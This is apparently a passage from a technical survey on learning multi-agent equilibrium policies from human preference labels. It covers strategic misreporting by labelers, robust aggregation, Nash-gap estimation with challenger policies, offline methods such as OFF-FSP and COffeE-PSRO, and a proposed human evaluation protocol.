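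Uniform exaggeration leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, but reversing the order of some outcomes can change them. In the game with the stove and the sink, suppose the first cook's labels falsely imply that she would rather share a crowded stove than wash up. The only equilibrium of the fitted game then gives her the stove and sends her colleague to the sink. This is also an equilibrium of the real game, and the false labels have only removed the other equilibria, which she likes less. Its true Nash gap is therefore zero, so even a perfect measurement of the gap would not reveal the false labels.

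### The cost of rewarding honesty

A learning method is strategyproof if no labeler can expect a better result by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case, or 20% with five labelers.

The proof uses the classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among such rules. Suppose five people each value their own favourite at 1, a shared second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost nothing. The shared choice is worth nearly 5 in total, but following any one person gives a total of about 1. A rule designed to find such compromises would give people a reason to misstate how much they like them.

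Stronger assumptions allow a better trade-off. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose fitting a reward for each labeler, taking the median of the labelers' weights on each feature, and choosing the policy that does best under the most pessimistic plausible median. If five labelers report weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median and the average are both 3. If the last labeler reports 500 instead, the average rises to 102 but the median stays at 3.

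With $k$ labelers and $n$ comparisons from each, the most labeler $i$ can gain by misreporting is of order $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\kappa_i$ is small if that labeler's comparisons cover all policies well. The stated welfare loss is of order $\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n}$, with the second term also multiplied by a measure of coverage. Adding labelers reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of labelers doubles, each must provide four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant.

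This guarantee requires that policies can adjust the average of each feature independently. In a kitchen, for example, they would have to be able to serve more dishes without affecting collisions. The proof also assumes that the median approaches the average as more labelers join, which need not happen when opinions are skewed. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.34, but the median stays at −0.1 however many people take part. The method would then discourage the feature even though the group as a whole benefits from it.

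*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that count only which side each person takes on each decision. People gain nothing by exaggerating, because strong and weak preferences count equally. One such rule picks a person at random and follows their choice. For the two plans above, it would choose each plan half the time, giving an expected total of 3.5 instead of 4.

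The loss can be much larger when a minority cares intensely and the majority hardly cares. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the random rule's relative welfare loss has no upper bound. On four datasets of real human choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, the loss was limited because such extreme conflicts didn't arise. Their theory assumes people's preferences are known and treats decisions separately, whereas in a Markov game one decision affects which decisions come next.

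The methods in these papers choose one policy for a group of labelers, whose only strategic decision is what to report. None of the papers covers several agents in equilibrium. The owners of the two robots can misreport their preferences and then reprogram their robots, so a complete guarantee would have to remove the incentive to do either.

Payments could encourage honesty, but the engineer would have to arrange them before collecting the labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes that use payments to elicit honest opinions when nobody can check the truth. Some of these schemes reward agreement, which would be a mistake when the owners' interests conflict.

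### Checks on a fixed dataset

An engineer can compare judges only if they label on behalf of the same agent. Two honest judges for the second cook, each favouring the better shift 73% of the time, would agree on 61% of pairs, so modest agreement is not evidence of dishonesty. There is more reason for concern when a judge differs from the others mainly on pairs that affect the choice of policy. *Users as Annotators* (2025) mentions performance tests and questions with known answers as traditional quality controls. These catch careless judges, but a strategic judge can pass them and still answer the other questions dishonestly.

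She should also check how easily bad labels could change the equilibrium. In the second cook's comparisons, 24 of the 100 labels would have to be reversed to make the stove look better than the sink. If the count were 52 to 48, reversing three would be enough. If at most five labels are bad, she can trust the order in the first case but not in the second. In the first case, the difference could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.27, before allowing for sampling error, and she can use this range in the equilibrium calculation.

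In a larger game, she can leave out one judge, one recording session or a random few per cent of the labels at a time, refit the rewards and recompute the policy. If the robots' jobs change when a single session is left out, she should inspect that session before using the policy. It also helps to compute the original policy's estimated Nash gap under each new set of rewards, because the policy can change just by switching between two equally good equilibria.

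Methods that automatically detect bad labels have had some success with language models. Fujisawa et al. (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, report that their method found substantial noise in a public preference dataset from Anthropic, and that removing the suspect labels improved several training methods. In a game, the engineer should repeat the coverage audit after removing labels, because labels on rare deviations can look like outliers and may be the only evidence that an agent would gain by deviating.

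Finally, the engineer can limit how much any one judge affects the result. If several people can speak for an owner, she can fit each person's reward separately and use the median, so that nobody gains influence by labelling more pairs. She can also decide before labelling begins to choose among equilibria by a rule that ignores strength of preference, such as a coin toss between the two splits of the work. Exaggerating would then bring no benefit, but the first cook could still gain by falsely claiming that she would never wash up. To test that claim, the engineer can check what the cook did in the recordings when she found the stove already crowded.

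## Testing the learned policies

The engineer now has a policy for each robot and needs to test whether either owner would gain by reprogramming their robot, whether the outcome is good for both owners together, and whether people like what the robots do. No single score measures all three. The table shows the results of all three tests for the kitchen with the stove and the sink. The last column uses the values of the diner who likes watching people cook.

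| Behaviour | Nash gap | Total reward | Value to the diner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cooks split the work | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Each cook independently goes to the stove 80% of the time | 0 | 3.2 | 2.56 |
| Both cooks go to the stove | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The total reward ranks the rows from top to bottom, and the diner would rank them from bottom to top.

### Training a challenger for each agent

Suppose the engineer has a simulator that reproduces the kitchen and reports each cook's true reward. She can then estimate the Nash gap as follows:

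1. Fix the learned policies of all the agents except one.
2. Train a new policy, the challenger, for the remaining agent. It maximises only that agent's reward, so any single-agent method will do.
3. Run new episodes with the challenger and with the original policy, and subtract the average rewards.
4. Repeat this for every agent and add up the differences. Negative differences count as zero.

Apart from sampling error, the result is a lower bound. The true gap uses each agent's best response, whereas the challenger $\hat\pi_i$ is just one policy that the agent could adopt:

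$$V_i^{\hat\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}(s_1)\;\le\;V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s_1)$$

Suppose the second cook could gain 3 by a complicated manoeuvre that takes most of the shift, but his challenger finds only a simple one that gains 1, so his estimated gain is 1. A small estimate may therefore only mean that the challengers are weak, although a large one does show that the policies are not an equilibrium.

She can train several challengers with different methods, keep the best and measure its gain on new episodes, so that a lucky first estimate doesn't inflate the result. She can also test the challengers on a known weakness. If she programs both robots to crowd round the stove, each challenger should learn to move to the sink, which gains 1. If a challenger doesn't learn this, its failure to find a gain against other policies is only weak evidence that none exists.

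The test needs a small change when the plan uses a shared signal. In a test for a coarse correlated equilibrium, the other agents follow the signal and the challenger doesn't see it. If the owners could read the list of signals in advance, the challenger should see the list too.

### What fixed data can certify

Without a simulator, the engineer can show that some plans are not equilibria. Suppose one cook left the sink in several recordings while the other followed the plan, and he clearly preferred those shifts in his labels. He then has a reason to deviate, which is enough to reject the plan. To accept a plan, the engineer would need evidence about every deviation.

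The surrogate from the equilibrium calculation can provide this evidence, but only if the data cover the deviations well. Nguyen and Wellman consider such coverage infeasible in large games, even for a single policy. The engineer could train a simulator on the recordings and run challengers in it, but they might miss a profitable deviation because the simulator mispredicts its result. They might also exploit the simulator's errors, so their gains in it are not a lower bound on the real gap.

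### Offline fictitious self-play

Two recent methods search for equilibria in fixed data, although both learn from recorded rewards. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) developed one of them, offline fictitious self-play (OFF-FSP), for zero-sum games in *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games*. They illustrate the problem with recordings of rock, paper, scissors in which both players choose rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%.

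| Policy | Average score against the recorded opponent | Nash gap if both players use it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the recorded play | 0 | 0.8 |
| Always play paper | 0.4 | 2 |
| Play each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |

Always playing paper scores best against the recorded opponents but has the largest Nash gap, so a benchmark that reports only those scores would rank the most exploitable policy first.

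OFF-FSP avoids this by changing the opponent during training without collecting new games. It repeats three steps:

1. Reweight the recorded games so that they resemble games against the opponent's current average policy.
2. Learn an approximate best response from the reweighted data, with a single-agent method that avoids poorly recorded actions.
3. Mix this response into the player's own average policy. In round $k$, it gets a weight of $1/k$.

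The weight of a recorded move is the probability that the new opponent would make all the choices leading to it, divided by the same probability for the recorded opponent. Suppose the recorded opponent played rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, while the new opponent plays all three equally often. Each round against rock then counts $(1/3)/0.6\approx0.56$ times, and each round against paper or scissors counts $(1/3)/0.2\approx1.67$ times. In longer games these ratios multiply, so ten choices with a ratio of 1.67 give a weight of about 165, and a few recordings can dominate the result. Weighting cannot recreate a choice that the recorded opponent never made.

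Chen and colleagues tested OFF-FSP on two poker games and a board game, with 10,000 recorded games in each dataset. The three games are small enough for the researchers to compute the Nash gap, which they call NashConv. OFF-FSP had the lowest gap in most cases, though on expert recordings it only matched imitation. When they replaced the cautious learner in the second step with an ordinary one, the gap stayed high in a poker test.

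Chen and colleagues also built a robot arm that defends three baskets against a person throwing a ball. The data consisted of 200 throws, 50 of them from experts. Because the Nash gap is hard to compute with a human opponent, they report the robot's win rate against ten throwers, with 20 throws at each basket. OFF-FSP won 82% overall and 75% at its weakest basket. The same cautious learner without self-play won 68% overall but only 40% at its weakest basket. The weakest basket is a simple best-response test, since a thrower who noticed the weakness would always aim there. Each weakest-basket figure is based on 20 throws, so its standard error is about 10 percentage points.

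### Conservative equilibrium discovery

Nguyen and Wellman's method, COffeE-PSRO, also works when the players' interests are only partly opposed. It trains four models of the game on the recordings and treats disagreement between their reward predictions as uncertainty. It then builds up a set of strategies, repeatedly adding one that responds well to the current solution and avoids uncertain situations. In some training episodes, the new strategy faces a player who acts at random, and it learns to keep the game in situations where the models agree. This favours strategies for which the data can help predict opponents' deviations. Finally, the method uses the highest and lowest payoffs the models predict to choose a mixture of strategies.

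The test was a bargaining game in which two players divide a pool of items, each knowing only their own valuations. The table shows the estimated Nash gap, averaged over ten trials. The two baselines also use the learned models but don't penalise uncertainty, and one of them mixes its solution with imitation of the recorded play. The methods in all three columns use the same cautious rule to choose the final mixture.

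| Recorded games | Recorded play | COffeE-PSRO | No penalty | No penalty, mixed with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Random | 3.98 | 4.88 | 3.79 |
| 500 | Equilibria | 1.96 | 2.11 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 | Random | 2.12 | 3.68 | 2.92 |
| 1,000 | Equilibria | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.98 |
| 2,000 | Random | 1.40 | 2.79 | 2.65 |
| 2,000 | Equilibria | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.82 |

COffeE-PSRO did best in four of the six cases. With 500 random games, the imitation baseline was slightly better, perhaps because the models can't estimate uncertainty well from so little data.

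To obtain these figures, Nguyen and Wellman trained challengers in the real game against each of the last 20 solutions from a run. They then compared each solution with the most successful of all the challengers and offline strategies, using 1,000 simulated games for each pairing. The estimates can still miss profitable deviations outside this set of strategies.

Nguyen and Wellman also used the real game to choose the method's settings. They tuned them by the true gap on one dataset of 1,000 random games and kept them for the other datasets. On the tuning dataset, the gap ranged from 2.12 to 3.75 depending on the settings, compared with 3.25 for a baseline without the penalty. An engineer with only recordings couldn't tune the method this way, and couldn't rely on the models' accuracy either. Stronger penalties led to strategies whose payoffs the models predicted more accurately, but moderate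 penalties gave the lowest gaps.

### What changes with preference labels

If the data contained comparisons instead of recorded rewards, both methods would have to use fitted rewards. OFF-FSP's weights would stay the same because they depend only on the players' actions. But OFF-FSP assumes that the rewards sum to zero, and rewards fitted to two judges' labels generally won't, even if the players' interests are exactly opposed. If the game is known to be zero-sum, the engineer can fit one player's reward and use its negative for the other.

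COffeE-PSRO would need a different correction. Two fitted reward models could make the same prediction for every comparison and still differ by a constant, which the method would wrongly count as uncertainty. Measuring every reward relative to the same reference episode removes the problem.

A challenger that relies on fitted rewards can also miss errors in them. If the reward model overvalues wiping the counter, the plan and the challenger may both wipe it all day, and the estimated gap will be small. To detect such errors, the engineer can show an owner new episodes of the plan and of the challenger without saying which is which. If the owner usually prefers the challenger's episodes, that is evidence of a real incentive to deviate. If the owner prefers the plan's, the challenger may have exploited a mistake in the reward model, and a better challenger might still find a real gain.

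The units also change. A fitted gain of 0.2 means that a judge would favour the deviation in about 55% of comparisons between two fixed episodes. The scale depends on how consistent each judge is, so the evaluator should report each agent's gain separately, not just the sum.

### What the main experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the Nash gap, but their experiments measure a team's returns. The results therefore support only the conclusion that agents can learn useful team behaviour from comparisons.

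The simulators provide true rewards, so Zhang and colleagues could have tested for equilibrium. They could have frozen all but one of their trained agents and trained a new policy for the remaining one to see whether it earned more reward. In Tag, they could also have retrained the opponent to see whether it could escape the pursuers, which had trained against only one fixed policy.

Returns and win rates are more appropriate for O-MAPL, since Bui and colleagues aim only for a good team policy.

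### Simulated and model-generated labels

In all of these preference experiments, the labels came from a formula, a rule or a language model instead of human judges. Zhang and colleagues generated labels from true returns, which can be used to check whether an algorithm recovers a known reward. But the algorithm assumes the same formula that produced the labels, so the experiment can't show what happens when people are inconsistent, overlook something or care about the order of events.

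Bui and colleagues' rule about dataset quality favours a skilled team's episode even if the team played badly in it. O-MAPL had a higher win rate with labels from GPT-4o than with the rule's labels on 18 of 19 StarCraft tasks, averaging 38.5% against 35.1%. This suggests that GPT-4o's labels more reliably favoured play that wins battles. Nobody compared the labels with human judgements, so it is unknown whether people would have chosen the same episodes.

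*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which concerns language-model agents, describes a way to check model-generated labels. Three language models score each episode, and the median becomes its score. Large disagreements get a further review, and a separate model then compares the two episodes in each pair directly. Two people then independently judge a sample. Their agreement on 51 pairs about refusing unsafe requests had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

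The procedure discards cases that remain ambiguous, which is sensible if an engineer needs only the order of two episodes. If she also needs the size of the difference, she should be careful about copying the whole procedure, because removing close cases would make the remaining differences look too large.

### Human judges

In 2025, Bui and colleagues wrote that no human-labelled preference datasets existed for multi-agent reinforcement learning. This may still be true for whole episodes of play. The closest later dataset appears to be the one in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), where eight software engineers spent four weeks choosing between possible decisions by simulated characters. They produced 57,239 preference pairs. The interface showed three candidates in random order, which helps prevent bias towards one position. Only one person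 judged each step, so the dataset can't be used to measure how often people agree. Each label also covers a single decision, so the labels don't show which whole episode an agent's owner would prefer.

*SPLC* (2026) trains robots to move through crowds and generates its labels automatically from fixed criteria, citing the difficulty of getting enough accurate human feedback as a reason.

Human labels are more common in single-agent research, and the datasets can be small. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses existing sets of 100 or 500 expert-labelled pairs. In a pilot for *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each answered 100 questions to teach an agent to reach a goal in a maze. The best version scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for training on the true reward. The pooled labels worked better than most individuals' labels did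 alone.

A comparable pilot with two agents seems affordable. Testing for an equilibrium would take more work, because each agent needs its own judge and the pairs being compared must include deviations from the learned policies.

### A test protocol

A study that claims to find equilibrium policies people prefer could test them as follows:

1. Fix the policies and all settings before testing, and state whether a simulator helped to choose any of them.
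2. Train several challengers for each agent, check that they can find a planted weakness, and report each agent's gain.
3. Report each agent's average reward beside the collective value. On the worktop, a total of 5 conceals that one cook gets 5 and the other gets 0.
4. Ask people to compare new episodes of the learned policies with episodes of the recorded behaviour and of a simple baseline.
5. Test each policy with partners that it did not meet in training.

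The people in the fourth step should be different from those who labelled the training data, unless the test concerns a particular owner's wishes. They should see the episodes in random order, without knowing which method produced them. Several people should judge some of the same pairs, so that the researchers can measure agreement. If people really prefer the new policies 60% of the time, a study needs about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split, and repeated showings of the same few episodes don't count as independent. Each agent's own judge should answer questions about that agent's interests, and whoever speaks for the restaurant should answer questions about the restaurant as a whole.

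The fifth step is necessary because an agent's equilibrium policy is only guaranteed to be a best response while the others follow the same equilibrium. Suppose one training run gives the stove to the first cook and another gives it to the second. Both plans have a Nash gap of zero and a total reward of 6. If the engineer pairs the first cook from one run with the second cook from the other, they either both use the stove and get 1 each, or both stand at the sink and get nothing. She can find such clashes easily by swapping agents between training runs, and can then add weaker agents and people as partners.

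*Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 20 people played a version of Overcooked with a helper agent. When participants were free to choose a strategy, six adapted to the helper by taking a bowl from where it passed items, and only two of them finished the task. All ten who ignored the helper's bowl and fetched their own finished it. When participants were given a fixed strategy, everyone succeeded, and the average time fell from 93 to 46 seconds. They also reported less frustration and mental effort.

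The participants did not label any episodes, and Bhambri and colleagues used simulated partners and simulated judges for their experiments on preference learning. The learned agents did worse when the partner switched between three strategies than when it always used the same one, and much worse when they trained without seeing how the partner really behaved. A human test should therefore record completion times and effort as well as success, and include partners who don't adapt to the robot.
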